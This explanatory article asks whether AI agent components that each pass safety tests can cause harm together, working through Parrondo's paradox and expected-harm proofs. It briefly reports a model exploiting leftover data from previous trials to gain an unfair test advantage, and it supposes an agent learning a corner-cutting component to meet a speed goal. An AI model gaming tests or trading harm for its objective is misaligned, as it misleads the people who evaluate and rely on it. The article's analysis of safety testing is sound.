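# Can individually safe components make an unsafe AI agent? Parrondo's paradox and the limits of testing parts separately

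## What does it mean to test an AI agent one part at a time?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, works towards a goal by taking actions, looking at the results and choosing what to do next. Asked about a meeting room, a chatbot replies with a sentence, while an agent might open the calendar, find the room taken, move another meeting and send out the invitations. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists the components of such a system: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

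Developers can run, and therefore test, most of these parts separately. But an agent built from parts that all passed might still do harm. This possibility has a precedent in Parrondo's paradox, in which two losing gambling games become a winning one when a player alternates between them.

A component is any part of an agent that someone can test separately. Tools are software functions that the model can call, for instance to read a file or send an email. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do one kind of task. Stored memories are also components, as are sub-agents, which the main agent gives part of the job. Another component is a sub-policy, a rule or trained behaviour that chooses the agent's actions for one part of a task, such as handling a refund request. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes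 planning in agents as layered in roughly this way, with upper levels that break a goal into pieces and lower levels that turn the pieces into actions.

### An office assistant and its state

Suppose a company runs an office assistant with three components. One reads and summarizes internal files. Another edits settings, such as who may see a folder. The third publishes pages on the company's website, but it may only use material from folders open to all staff.

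A manager asks for a web page about the new pay scale. The reader opens the payroll file and saves a summary that includes names and salaries in the drafts folder. Several colleagues need to comment, so the settings editor opens the folder to all staff. The publisher finds a finished draft in an open folder and puts it online. Each component did what it was built to do, but together they made everyone's salary public.

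The state connects the three steps. It is everything left by earlier steps that can affect the next one, including files, permissions, memory and the model's context (the text the model works from when it picks its next action). *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on checking agents, uses a very similar definition and adds that an observer may be able to see only some of the state.

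The context is easier to overlook than files and permissions, but installing a skill changes it even when nobody uses the skill. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent starts up with the name and description of every installed skill in its context. When a task seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's full instructions into the context, and it may also read further files and run scripts that came with the skill. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so adding one tool could plausibly change how often an agent chooses the others.

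An agent can also wrongly treat text in its context as permission. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a review skill that reports, as a finding, that a request "appears documented". A later step then treats this finding as formal approval. In the office, a line in the reader's summary that the legal department has seen the file might be enough to get it published.

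Some of an agent's state persists after a run ends. An assistant with persistent memory starts Tuesday's work with whatever it stored on Monday. Mirto and colleagues counted only 40 papers on agents of this kind among the 262 papers in their set, compared with 150 on agents whose memory lasted for a single session.

### What a pass establishes

A component test is a safety test of one component run without the others, usually from a clean starting state. To test the publisher, the tester might give it a fresh drafts folder and a harmless sample page, then check what ends up on the website. A sequence test is a safety test of a whole run in which several components act one after another on a shared state. Here the tester would give the assistant the manager's request and let all three components work on it.

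Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines useful terms for either kind. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Testers run several trials because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader is the logic that scores them. The outcome is the final state of the environment, which may differ from the agent's account of it. A booking agent may write that it has booked your flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For safety, the outcome is clearly the right thing to check, because if the payroll file is on the website, it is exposed whatever the agent reports.

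A component passes if it produces few or no harmful outcomes over a set of trials from a chosen starting state, which is a narrower result than "safe" implies.

The number of trials limits what a test can show. A component that does harm in 3% of its runs has about a 5% chance of doing none in 100 independent trials (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.048). 100 harmless trials therefore make harm rates much above 3% implausible, but they don't rule out any lower rate.

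Testing a part also requires deciding what counts as harmful. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sort what skills can do into eight types, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and list ten forbidden combinations. They call a skill "individually safe" if its own abilities match none of the ten, but note that such a skill might still be malicious or have security holes.

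The starting state of a test causes most of the trouble later. Anthropic has good reason to advise testers to start every trial from a clean environment. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftover data can also make the agent look better than it is. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the recorded history of code changes from previous trials.

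But in use, only the first step of a run starts clean. In the office example, the publisher starts with a folder that the reader has filled and the settings editor has opened, and a test with a fresh folder doesn't cover that case. A tester could improve the component test by using a filled and opened folder, but it's hard to know in advance which of the many possible leftovers to set up. The natural way to find out is to run the other components first, which is almost a sequence test.

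### Two meanings of harm

Some harms accumulate and can be offset by benefits. The harm rate is then the average harm per step, with benefits counted as negative harm. Suppose each correct page the assistant publishes saves the staff ten minutes of answering questions, and each page with an outdated figure takes up thirty minutes of their time. If one page in five is wrong, the harm rate is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 minutes per page, so the assistant saves time overall. At one in four, the gains and losses cancel, and at one in three, the staff lose more than three minutes per page.

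Other harms are single events that nobody can undo. No number of useful pages makes up for publishing the payroll. OpenClaw, the project behind a widely used open-source agent, gives an example in which a skill written in good faith can direct an agent to a command that wipes a company's live systems if the agent sets one option wrongly. For such harms, what matters is the probability that they happen at least once in a run.

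(There are cases in between. A page that stayed up for forty seconds may or may not be a leak, depending on who loaded it.)

The argument about safe parts differs for the two kinds of harm. For offsettable harm, it depends on how much of its time the agent spends in good and bad situations. Combining components can change those proportions and turn a positive average negative or a negative one positive, so the arithmetic of Parrondo's games could apply. Forbidden outcomes aren't averaged, so the argument there depends on whether some order of steps leads to one and how likely the agent is to take those steps. An assistant can save its company hundreds of hours a year and still leak the payroll once, or leak nothing and consistently waste everyone's time. Results about one kind of harm don't settle the other, so a report that an agent "passed" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind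 the testers had in mind.

### The independence assumption

Judging a whole agent from separate test results requires an assumption that links the two. People usually assume independence, meaning that a component's harm rate is the same whatever ran before it, so separate results can be added or multiplied. They rarely state this assumption. Mirto and colleagues find a similar one in ordinary software testing, where evidence about components, together with tests of a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the system. They point out that software engineers never regarded this inference as automatic.

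The assumption comes in three forms, and it helps to keep them apart because they can fail separately.

*A component behaves the same whatever ran before.* If the publisher causes two minutes of net harm per page when it starts from a clean folder, it causes two minutes per page from any folder the other components might leave behind. Under this assumption, we can forecast the total harm by multiplying each component's harm rate by the number of steps it will take and adding up the results. The assumption is reasonable for a tool that converts dates between formats. It is much less reasonable for anything that acts on a folder's permissions, or for a model whose next action depends on the text that earlier steps gave it.

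*A set of components can do only what its members can do.* A capability is something an agent can do, such as reading files or sending data over a network. On this assumption, if the reader cannot leak the payroll because it cannot send anything out, and the publisher cannot leak it because it has no access to it, then the two together cannot leak it either. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states this assumption precisely. Let cl(A) be everything reachable from a set of capabilities A after applying all the rules for combining capabilities. The assumption is then that cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), meaning that pooling two sets of capabilities makes nothing reachable that neither set could reach alone. One rule that needs two capabilities at once is enough to make the equation false. Spera concludes that testing components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee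 about the system, however carefully people designed the components. The equation can fail even when every component behaves exactly as it did in its test, so evidence that behaviour stays constant does not help here.

*Probabilities can be multiplied along a chain.* Suppose each of the assistant's three components avoids a harmful outcome in 99% of its trials. The chance that all three do so in a single run is then calculated as 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. This kind of multiplication is valid in some settings. Anthropic uses it to calculate how often an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row at the same task (0.75 cubed, about 42%), where each attempt starts from a fresh environment.

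A chain is another matter. The general formula for three steps is

P(all safe) = P(reader safe) × P(settings editor safe, given what the reader left) × P(publisher safe, given what both left).

The component tests measured the last two factors from a clean start, and the rules of probability don't allow that substitution. Earlier steps can change the risk of later ones even when they go well. In the payroll story, neither the summary in an internal folder nor the folder that colleagues could open hurt anyone, but those two steps made the publisher's next move a disaster. Multiplication can also overstate how many runs go wrong, because if the same misreading of the manager's request makes all three components fail, their failures will tend to occur in the same runs.

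### Why people test parts anyway

Whole runs are slow and hard to learn from. In *Position*, a paper about agents that write software, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) observe that a single task can take hours and still yield little information. When the agent fails, the developer often can't tell which part broke. They want tests of separate components alongside the end-to-end scores, much as programmers have long tested both individual functions and the assembled program. Their concern is how well agents code, but the point about diagnosis also applies to safety, because someone who knows only that the payroll got out does not yet know what to repair.

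The number of possible runs is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues had 651 skills that passed inspection individually, which makes 211,575 pairs and about 275 million ordered sequences of three different skills. Varying the task or the files would add more runs.

It is also unclear who would test the parts together. Skills follow an open format, and the Agent Skills project advertises that an author can build a skill once and use it in any compatible agent. A skill's author therefore doesn't know what else will be installed alongside it. The user knows the full list but probably wrote none of the skills on it. The practical option left is to vet each part as it arrives, and official advice such as the Australian Signals Directorate's includes this in the form of approved lists of tools and versions.

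ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw's agent, tests skills one at a time on a large scale. According to OpenClaw, three scanners examine each newly published version of a skill. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a static analysis checks for dangerous patterns in the code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for problems such as hidden instructions and abilities broader than the skill needs. An AI agent then weighs their findings together with the skill's origin and moderation history, and labels the version Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues released the results for 67,453 skill versions in *ClawHub Security Signals*, with one verdict for each version.

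Even judging a single skill is difficult. No two of the scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged, which OpenClaw attributes to their looking for different dangers. None of the evidence behind a verdict concerns the other skills on a user's machine. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) reports that ClawHub skills labelled clean can still cause safety violations when an agent chains them. OpenClaw itself warns people browsing the registry that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe", and advises them to check which permissions a skill requests before they install it.

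## How can two losing games add up to a winning one?

The independence assumption can fail in games simple enough to work out by hand. In game A, the player loses $1 on every play. In game B, the player wins $3 if their capital (the money they have left) is an even number of dollars and loses $5 if it is odd.

Starting from $100, a player who plays only A drops to $99, $98, $97 and so on. A player who plays only B goes to $103, $98, $101, $96, losing $2 every two plays. But if the player alternates, beginning with B, the capital goes to $103, $102, $105, $104, a gain of $2 every two plays. Each play of A still loses a dollar, but it makes the capital even again before the next play of B, so B's $5 loss never occurs.

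This works only from the right starting point. From $101, the same alternation gives 96, 95, 90, 89, a loss of $6 every two plays. Choosing the game at random loses $1 a play on average, the same as playing A or B alone. Every win or loss is an odd number of dollars, so the capital switches between even and odd whichever game the player picks, and B's good and bad outcomes come up equally often.

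Games like these are easy to misjudge because whether they win or lose depends on how often the player is in each state. In 2004 Thomas Philips and Andrew Feldman, who thought Parrondo's result unremarkable, offered a simple pair of their own, in which the state is the player's capital. Their game A loses $2 on odd capital and $1 on even capital, while their game B wins $6 on odd capital and loses $7 on even capital. Shu and Wang (2014), in *Beyond Parrondo's Paradox*, point out that B wins on its own, even though the average of 6 and −7 is negative. Adding 6 to an odd number gives another odd number, so a player who starts with $10 goes to $3, $9, $15, $21 and never loses again.

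### Parrondo's games

The physicist Juan Parrondo presented his games at a workshop in 1996, in a manuscript titled "How to cheat a bad mathematician". The player bets $1 on each toss. In Game A, the player tosses a slightly unfair coin and wins with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. Game B has two coins. If the player's capital is a multiple of three, they toss a bad coin and win with probability 1/10 − ε. Otherwise they toss a good coin and win with probability 3/4 − ε.

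When ε = 0 and B is played repeatedly, the bad coin comes up more than a third of the time in the long run, even though only one number in three is a multiple of three. If it came up exactly a third of the time, the player would win B with probability 1/3 × 1/10 + 2/3 × 3/4, or about 0.53, and B would be a good game to play.

The assumption is wrong because some amounts of capital come up more often than others. A player with $9 tosses the bad coin and nine times out of ten drops to $8. At $8 the player tosses the good coin and three times out of four returns to $9. *Brownian motion and gambling* (Parrondo and Dinís, 2014) describes the capital as jumping between a multiple of three and the number just below it, so B's rules bring the player to the bad coin more often than one toss in three.

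How much more often follows from a short calculation. Only the remainder after dividing the capital by three matters, so there are three states: 0 (a multiple of three), 1 and 2. The next state depends only on the current one and the coin toss, which makes this a Markov chain. Let π₀, π₁ and π₂ be the long-run shares of time in the three states. In the long run, the share of time in a state must equal the share flowing into it, so for game B

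π₀ = 1/4 π₁ + 3/4 π₂

π₁ = 1/10 π₀ + 1/4 π₂

π₂ = 9/10 π₀ + 3/4 π₁

For example, the player arrives in state 0 by losing from state 1 (probability 1/4) or by winning from state 2 (probability 3/4). Since the shares add up to 1, the solution is π₀ = 5/13, π₁ = 2/13 and π₂ = 6/13. These long-run shares are the chain's stationary distribution.

The bad coin is therefore used 5/13 of the time, or about 38%. It loses the player an average of 80 cents a toss (0.1 − 0.9), while the good coin earns 50 cents (0.75 − 0.25). The average result per toss is 5/13 × (−0.8) + 8/13 × 0.5 = 0, so B breaks even. The same two coins would make a profit if the player spent any smaller share of the time on multiples of three.

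Game A provides that smaller share. Its coin doesn't depend on the capital, so playing A alone would put the player in each of the three states a third of the time. Suppose the player tosses a fair coin before every turn to choose between A and B. The chance of winning a turn is then (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3 on a multiple of three and (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 0.625 elsewhere. Solving the three equations again with these numbers gives π₀ = 245/709, or about 0.346. A turn now loses 40 cents on average on a multiple of three and earns 25 cents elsewhere, so mixing two games that each break even gains the player 18/709 of a dollar, or about 2.5 cents, per turn on average.

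With ε = 0.005, A loses 0.010 a game on average and B loses about 0.0087, yet the fair mixture gains about 0.0157. In the mixture, turns at A still lose 0.010 each, but turns at B gain about 0.04 each instead of losing. Once ε exceeds about 0.013, the mixture loses as well.

This is the Parrondo effect, in which mixing or alternating two processes changes the sign of the long-run average by changing how often the player visits each state. Parrondo and Dinís call the mechanism "reorganisation of trends". Game B has a good coin that tends to win, and mixing in game A, which loses slightly on its own, makes the player use that coin more often.

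### Why a mixture can cross from losing to winning

A game with B's structure wins in the long run if capital that starts on a multiple of three is more likely to reach the next multiple above before the next one below than the other way around. If p₀ is the chance of winning a round on a multiple of three and p₁ the chance elsewhere, the odds of going up rather than down are p₀p₁² to (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)², so the game wins if the first product is larger.

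*Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026), an overview of the field, takes this approach with ε = 0.01. A player of game A has about a 0.47 chance of getting $3 ahead before falling $3 behind. The shortcut gives about 0.44 for B and 0.51 for the fair mixture.

Shu and Wang show this geometrically. They plot each game with B's structure as a point on a plane, with one of its two winning probabilities on each axis. The games that break even form a curve, with winning games on one side and losing games on the other. A random mixture of A and B lies on the straight line between their points. Because the curve bends, a straight line between two points on the losing side can pass through the winning side.

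The proportions matter because a mixture with too much of either game sits near one end of the line, among the losing games. *Parrondo's Paradox* (2016) reports simulations in which the combined game won only for a middle range of mixing probabilities. By the shortcut above, with ε = 0.005, the mixture wins when A is played on between about 7% and 85% of the turns.

Swapping every chance of winning with the matching chance of losing makes two winning games combine into a losing one, with all the figures the same except for their signs. Shu and Wang also simulated this reversed version, which is the relevant one for components that pass their tests. They found weaker forms of the effect too. For example, combining a losing game with a slightly winning one can earn more than playing the winning game alone.

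### The order of play and the starting capital

Instead of choosing between the games at random, a player can follow a repeating pattern. AAB, for instance, means two plays of A, then one of B, repeated indefinitely. In *Limit theorems for Parrondo's paradox*, Ethier and Lee (2009) calculated the gain for such patterns. They proved that any number of plays of A followed by any number of plays of B makes a winning pattern if ε is small enough, except for AB.

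| How the player chooses | Average gain per game (ε = 0) |
|---|---|
| Only A, or only B | 0 |
| AB | 0 |
| AAB | 0.020 |
| AABB | 0.025 |
| A fair coin before each turn | 0.025 |
| ABB | 0.068 |
| ABABB | 0.076 |

The pattern AB fails because the capital is a multiple of three exactly 5/13 of the time when the player reaches B, the same share as under B alone. Playing A first changes how the remaining time divides between the other two states, but B uses the good coin in both, so the player's overall odds don't improve. The pattern breaks even at ε = 0 and loses with any bias against the player.

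In ABB, the timing is much better. The capital is a multiple of three at 28% of the first plays of B and 34% of the second. After those two plays, it's a multiple of three about 45% of the time, which would be the worst point to play B again. But A comes next, and its odds are the same whatever the capital is. With ε = 0.005, the pattern still earns about 5.8 cents a game, according to Scientific American's *A Mathematical Paradox Shows How Combining Losing Strategies Can Create a Win*.

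Luis Dinís found in *Optimal sequence for Parrondo games* (2014) that no repeating pattern beats ABABB. According to Cut the Knot's *Parrondo Paradox*, the best random mixture picks A with probability 0.4145, which raises the gain only from 0.025 to 0.026. ABABB uses A in nearly the same proportion, two turns in five, but earns almost three times as much as that mixture.

These gains are still modest. In *How strong can the Parrondo effect be?*, Ethier and Lee (2019) asked how large they could get if game B were redesigned. They kept A as a fair coin and used B's bad coin whenever the player's capital was a multiple of r, where r can be any whole number from three upwards. The bad coin wins with probability ρ^(r−1)/(1 + ρ^(r−1)) and the good coin with probability 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. These probabilities make B break even on its own, and r = 3 with ρ = 1/3 gives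 Parrondo's coins. Ethier and Lee proved that, with $1 stakes, the average gain per game can come as close to $1 as one likes, which means winning almost every game.

The reason is clearest when ρ = 0, because B then involves no luck. The player always loses on a multiple of r and always wins elsewhere. Someone who plays only B climbs to a multiple of r, then goes down one and up one forever, earning nothing. Playing A at the multiple gets them past it half the time, and B can then take them up to the next one.

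Ethier and Lee therefore use a pattern that plays AB several times over, say s times, to allow s attempts at getting past, and then plays B another r − 2 times to climb. When r is odd and the player starts on a multiple of r, one round of the pattern earns r dollars unless all s attempts fail, in which case it costs $1. The average gain per game is

r/(2s + r − 2) × (2ˢ − 1)/(2ˢ + 1).

The gain is 0.36 when r = 3 and s = 2, 0.71 when r = 25 and s = 5, and 0.993 when r = 3,125 and s = 11. It changes continuously as ρ moves away from 0, so games with a little luck in B can come just as close to 1.

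When r is even, the starting capital can decide whether the player wins or loses. With r = 4 and ρ = 1/3, the bad coin wins one time in 28 and the good coin three times in four, and each game on its own breaks even from any starting capital. But when the games are played in the pattern ABBB, Ethier and Lee's formulas give an average gain of 11/56 (about 0.196) per game if the starting capital is even, such as $100, and an average loss of 9/196 (about 0.046) per game if it is odd, such as $101.

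The extra dollar matters because every play changes the capital by $1, so it alternates between even and odd. The pattern has four plays, so a player who starts with an even number of dollars has an even number at the start of every round. Multiples of four are all even, so this player can get the bad coin only on the second of the three plays of B. A player who starts with an odd number can get it only on the first and third. This difference lasts however long they play, so even a million rounds starting from $100 wouldn't show what happens from $101.

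Parrondo's original games don't have this problem. Multiples of three are alternately odd and even, so the influence of the starting capital fades.

### A version that depends on past results

The rule about multiples of three is rather artificial. Parrondo and Dinís concede that it may not suit applications in biology or economics, and that games that don't depend on the player's capital would be better. Parrondo, Gregory Harmer and Derek Abbott had published a pair of such games in 2000.

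Game A stays the same. In the new game B, the state is the player's last two results, which determine the chance of winning. That chance is 9/10 − ε after two losses, 7/10 − ε after two wins, and 1/4 − ε after one of each.

The mechanism is the same as before. If wins and losses came at random, the last two results would differ half the time. Under B alone with ε = 0, they differ 6/11 of the time (about 55%), so the bad coins are used just often enough to cancel the profit from the good ones. Mixing in game A brings that share closer to half, so the bad coins are used less often. Ethier and Lee calculate a gain of 5/429, or about 0.012, per game for the fair random mixture.

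However, the best order here is AB, the one simple pattern that failed in the original games. It earns 1/44, or about 0.023, per game, nearly twice as much as ABB. So you can't infer a good order for one pair of games from a good order for another, even when the mechanism is the same.

### Where the games came from

Parrondo based his games on a device from physics called a Brownian ratchet. Small particles in a liquid move at random because molecules keep hitting them. This is called Brownian motion, and the ratchet turns it into movement in one direction. In 1992, Armand Ajdari and Jacques Prost described the kind of ratchet behind the games.

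Parrondo and Dinís explain the paradox with particles on an energy landscape shaped like the teeth of a saw. Each valley has a peak close by on its right and one farther away on its left. While the landscape is switched on, the particles settle in the valleys. When it is off, they spread out equally in both directions. When it comes back on, many that drifted right have passed the nearby peak and slide into the next valley. Most that drifted the same distance left haven't reached a peak, so they slide back. Repeated switching therefore moves the particles to the right.

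If a weak force also pushes the particles left, they drift left when the landscape is permanently on or permanently off, but switching it on and off can still move them right. In the games, the player's capital corresponds to a particle's position, and ε to the weak force. Game A corresponds to the landscape being off, and Game B to it being on. Game B's bad coin corresponds to the short stretch of the landscape that pushes particles back, and its good coin to the longer stretch that pushes them forward.

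The timing has to be right here too. The switching interval must be roughly the time a particle takes to drift to the nearest peak.

(The ratchet doesn't provide free energy. The particles can do work against the force, but Parrondo and Dinís note that the device obeys the second law of thermodynamics and is much less efficient than that law allows.)

### Is it a paradox, and does it matter outside designed games?

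Philips and Feldman argued in their 2004 paper "Parrondo's Paradox is not Paradoxical" that the result is not a contradiction. According to Di Crescenzo's summary in *A Parrondo Paradox in Reliability Theory*, their reason is that two losing games are certain to lose when combined only if they are independent, and these are not. To see this, suppose B's coin were chosen at random instead of according to the capital, with the bad coin used 5/13 of the time. B would still break even at ε = 0, but so would every mixture of A and B, in any order.

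Abbott replied to this kind of complaint that "Parrondo's paradox" is just a name, like Simpson's paradox, and that nobody thinks it is a paradox in the strict sense. Ethier and Lee take the same view: by ordinary usage, a paradox only has to be surprising. Both sides accept the same mathematics, so not much hangs on the word. (The flaw in Philips and Feldman's own example doesn't affect their argument about independence, either.)

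The disagreement about uses is more substantial. Early accounts were ambitious. A magazine article from the New York Academy of Sciences (2001) connected the games with timing the stock market and choosing between political parties, though according to the article, nobody had found a reliable way to profit from a real losing portfolio. Harmer and Abbott suggested that if a falling birth rate and a falling death rate each harm a society, the two together might benefit it.

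In the title of their 2003 reply, Garud Iyengar and Rajeev Kohli called the paradox irrelevant to utility theory, stock buying and the emergence of life. They argued that before claiming the paradox explains anything else, people should set aside the talk of ratchets and identify what in the structure of the games causes the reversal.

Di Crescenzo warns that the effect doesn't apply to casino games or the stock market. The odds at roulette don't depend on how much money the player has, and a share price doesn't depend on whether a small investor's savings are a multiple of three. Without such a dependence, alternating between two losing bets only averages the losses.

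Di Crescenzo's example shows how broadly the name "Parrondo's paradox" is now used. A machine with two parts stops working when either part fails. Machine Y has parts at least as reliable as those of machine X, so it lasts longer on average, 51/64 of a time unit against 3/4. But if the builder of X chooses each of its two parts at random from the two kinds X already uses, the average rises to 13/16, and X outlasts Y. There is no shared state, and nothing happens in sequence. Some of the randomly built machines get two of the better part, and the time they gain exceeds the time lost by machines that get two of the worse one. Di Crescenzo acknowledges that randomizing Y in the same way would make it last at least as long on average as the randomized X.

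Biology is more promising, because organisms do change the conditions they live in. Two years after Parrondo's workshop, Vincent Jansen and Jin Yoshimura showed that a population can persist in an environment made up entirely of "sink" habitats, places where it would die out if it had to stay. Another candidate is a 2017 model, described in Scientific American, in which slime moulds alternate between living as solitary nomads and gathering in colonies. Colonies exhaust their surroundings, which recover while the moulds are nomadic. The state of the food supply takes the place of the player's capital, and the model needs no artificial rule about multiples of three.

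In *Paradoxical Survival*, an announcement from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, some researchers go much further and present the paradox as a possible "universal principle" behind the diversity and persistence of life.

To claim that Parrondo's paradox explains something in biology, researchers have to show that each of the two strategies loses on its own. In a 2018 exchange, Michael Jones, Jin Ming Koh and Kang Hao Cheong proposed that the survival of multicellular organisms was a consequence of the paradox. Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel replied that the survival of single-celled organisms rules this out, because a way of life that has lasted for billions of years is not a losing strategy.

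The same requirement applies to a recent medical example. In August 2025, Jian-Yue Guan and colleagues published simulations of two chemotherapy schedules, which Scientific American presents as an application of the paradox. High doses at intervals can leave resistant tumour cells behind, and a continuous low dose may be too weak to kill every cancer cell. Switching between the two at set times gave better results in the simulations, and the team plans laboratory tests. But the improvement is a Parrondo effect only if each schedule would fail to control the tumour when used alone, so the evidence has to include the long-run results of each one by itself.

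## Can two safe components do net harm by the same arithmetic?

Two safe components can do net harm by the same arithmetic, at least in theory. In Parrondo's games, each dollar won can stand for a unit of harm and each dollar lost for a unit of benefit, such as a minute of someone's time wasted or saved. Games A and B then become two components that each do slightly more good than harm, and the player's capital becomes the running total of net harm. With ε = 0.005, component B does harm on 9.5% of its steps when that total is a multiple of three and on 74.5% of them otherwise.

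In a long enough test, A alone has a harm rate of −0.010 and B alone has a rate of −0.0087, so both pass. If an agent tosses a fair coin before each step to choose between them, its harm rate under the independence assumption should be the average of the two test results, about −0.009. The true rate is +0.0157. Over 10,000 steps, the forecast is about 93 units of benefit, but the agent does about 157 units of harm.

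*State-Space Visualisation and Fractal Properties of Parrondo's Games* uses Y(G) for the average result of a game G and γ for the share of turns that go to A. The forecast is γY(A) + (1 − γ)Y(B), but the actual average is Y(γA + (1 − γ)B). The two differ because mixing the games changes how often each state comes up.

It isn't obvious which component to blame. Ethier and Lee calculated the effect of interrupting a very long run of B with a single turn of A. With ε = 0, their formula gives an extra gain of 24/169, or about 0.14, per interruption. In the reversed games, each use of A therefore leads to 0.14 units of harm. All of it arrives during the steps of B that follow, because A's own step breaks even. If harm were attributed to the component running at the time, B would get all the blame.

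Effects of this size are also hard to measure. By a common rough standard, an average should lie at least two standard errors from zero to count as more than chance. Under Ethier and Lee's variance formulas, the mixture would need roughly 14,000 steps to meet that standard. Showing that B alone does net good would take about 25,000 steps, and showing it for A would take 40,000.

### When the agent looks before it chooses

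An agent reads its context before it picks a tool, so a coin toss is a poor model of it. Dinis and Parrondo, in *Optimal strategies in collective Parrondo games*, call a way of switching "blind" if it uses no information about the state, such as tossing a coin or following a pattern like ABB. A player who can see the capital does better by playing A when it is a multiple of three and B otherwise. Dinis and Parrondo remark that the paradox "loses all its interest" if players may do this. Ethier and Lee describe the corresponding strategy in their redesigned games as optimal, "if it were legal".

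An agent isn't bound by any such rule. Suppose it uses component A when the total is a multiple of three and component B otherwise. The total is then a multiple of three on 35.1% of steps, and A does an average of 0.01 units of good on each of them. On the other 64.9%, B does an average of 0.49 units of harm. The average harm per step is 0.351 × (−0.01) + 0.649 × 0.49, or about 0.314 units, which is twenty times the rate under random mixing.

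| How the agent chooses (ε = 0.005) | Harm per step |
|---|---|
| Only A | −0.010 |
| Only B | −0.009 |
| A fair coin before each step | +0.016 |
| A on multiples of three, B otherwise | +0.314 |
| B on multiples of three, A otherwise | −0.276 |

The +0.314 is not paradoxical, because this agent never uses B on multiples of three. B does good there, and when B runs alone, that good makes up for the harm it does elsewhere.

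An agent could fall into this pattern without aiming at harm, if its goal tends to come with harm. Say component B is a quick way of closing customer complaints that cuts corners whenever a certain check is off. An agent trained to close complaints quickly might well learn to use B when the check is off. But an agent that used the same check to avoid harm could do much better than either component alone, as the −0.276 in the table illustrates. Separate tests of A and B can't distinguish these two agents, because the agents differ in how they choose between the components.

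Most agents observe only part of the state. *Winning in Sequential Parrondo Games by Players with Short-Term Memory* (2015) describes an extreme case, a player who knows neither the capital nor which of two relabelled games is which. This player can still produce the Parrondo effect by mixing the two games at random.

Good information and good intentions don't guarantee a good result either, if one decision covers many tasks. Dinis and Parrondo imagined a very large group of players. Each turn, a random 67.5% of them play, and all must play the same game. The person choosing the game knows everybody's capital and picks the one with the higher average return for that turn. With ε = 0.005, the group loses money steadily, while switching between the same two games without looking at anyone's capital makes money.

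This happens because B usually offers the better return on the next turn, but playing it pushes more of the group onto multiples of three, where B pays badly. Playing A would undo this, but it earns nothing at the time, so the chooser never picks it. Dinis and Parrondo compare this to killing the goose that laid the golden eggs. A supervisor running hundreds of similar tasks with two slightly harmful components could make the same mistake by always picking the less harmful one for the next step. Switching between the components on a fixed schedule might do less harm overall.

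### If every component is safe in every state

None of this can happen if, in every state the agent can reach, every component it could use there has an expected harm of zero or less on its next step. The expected total harm of a run is then zero or less, whatever the order of the components and whoever chooses them.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Pause the run just before any step. The state is now fixed, and so is the component about to run, whether a coin, a timetable or a clever agent picked it. By assumption, the expected harm of this step is zero or less.
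2. This holds for every history that could have led up to the pause. Averaging over all those histories therefore also gives zero or less.
3. The expected total is the sum of the expected harms of the separate steps. Adding up numbers that are all zero or less can't give a positive number.

The third step of the argument works even though the agent's steps influence one another, because expected values add whether or not the quantities are independent. The argument also holds if the agent decides when to stop, provided the run has a maximum length, because steps after the stop count as zero harm. But it holds only if "state" includes everything that affects the odds and the agent can't foresee the outcome of a random step.

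Anselmi and Gaujal (2026), in *Can a Weaker Player Win?*, apply this kind of reasoning to a player who repeatedly faces a stronger opponent and can choose between two styles of play. If both styles lose on average, the player's expected score falls with every game, whichever style the player chooses and whatever has happened so far. This makes the score a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its present one. They prove that as the match gets longer, the chance of being ahead at the end approaches zero under any strategy.

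A Parrondo effect can therefore make safe components harmful together only if at least one of them does net harm in some reachable state. Likewise, Cut the Knot notes that two losing games can't combine into a winning one if game A and both of B's coins are losing bets. Shu and Wang simulated the reverse case, in which A and both of B's coins favour the player, and the mixture also won.

In the reversed games, testing B alone does expose the harmful states. B does net harm whenever the total isn't a multiple of three, which is about 62% of the time when B runs alone and only about 65% when A is mixed in. A tester would have seen plenty of harm from B, but B's overall average was just below zero because the third state offset that harm. Reporting the results separately for each state would have shown average harm of +0.49 units a step in two states and −0.81 in the third.

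The theorem concerns expected totals, but people sometimes care about something else, such as whether a run ended with more harm than good. Anselmi and Gaujal give a chess example in which these two measures lead to different conclusions. When the weaker player plays offensively, she wins 45% of games and loses 55%. When she plays defensively, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest. Both styles lose on average, and past games don't affect the odds of the next one.

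In a two-game match, she attacks in the first game, then defends if she won it and attacks again if she lost. She wins the match with probability 0.3825 and loses it with probability 0.3025. But her expected score, games won minus games lost, is negative (about −0.18), because she usually wins the match by one game and always loses it by two.

If each win is a unit of harm and each loss a unit of benefit, this player is an agent whose components do net good in every state, yet more of its runs end in net harm than in net benefit. With one style that wins 49% and loses 51% of games and another that wins 2%, loses 3% and draws 95%, the chance of winning a 32-game match exceeds the chance of losing it by about 0.45. So a company that allows at most a third of its runs to end in net harm could still break that rule, even if every component passes in every state.

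### A limit on the error

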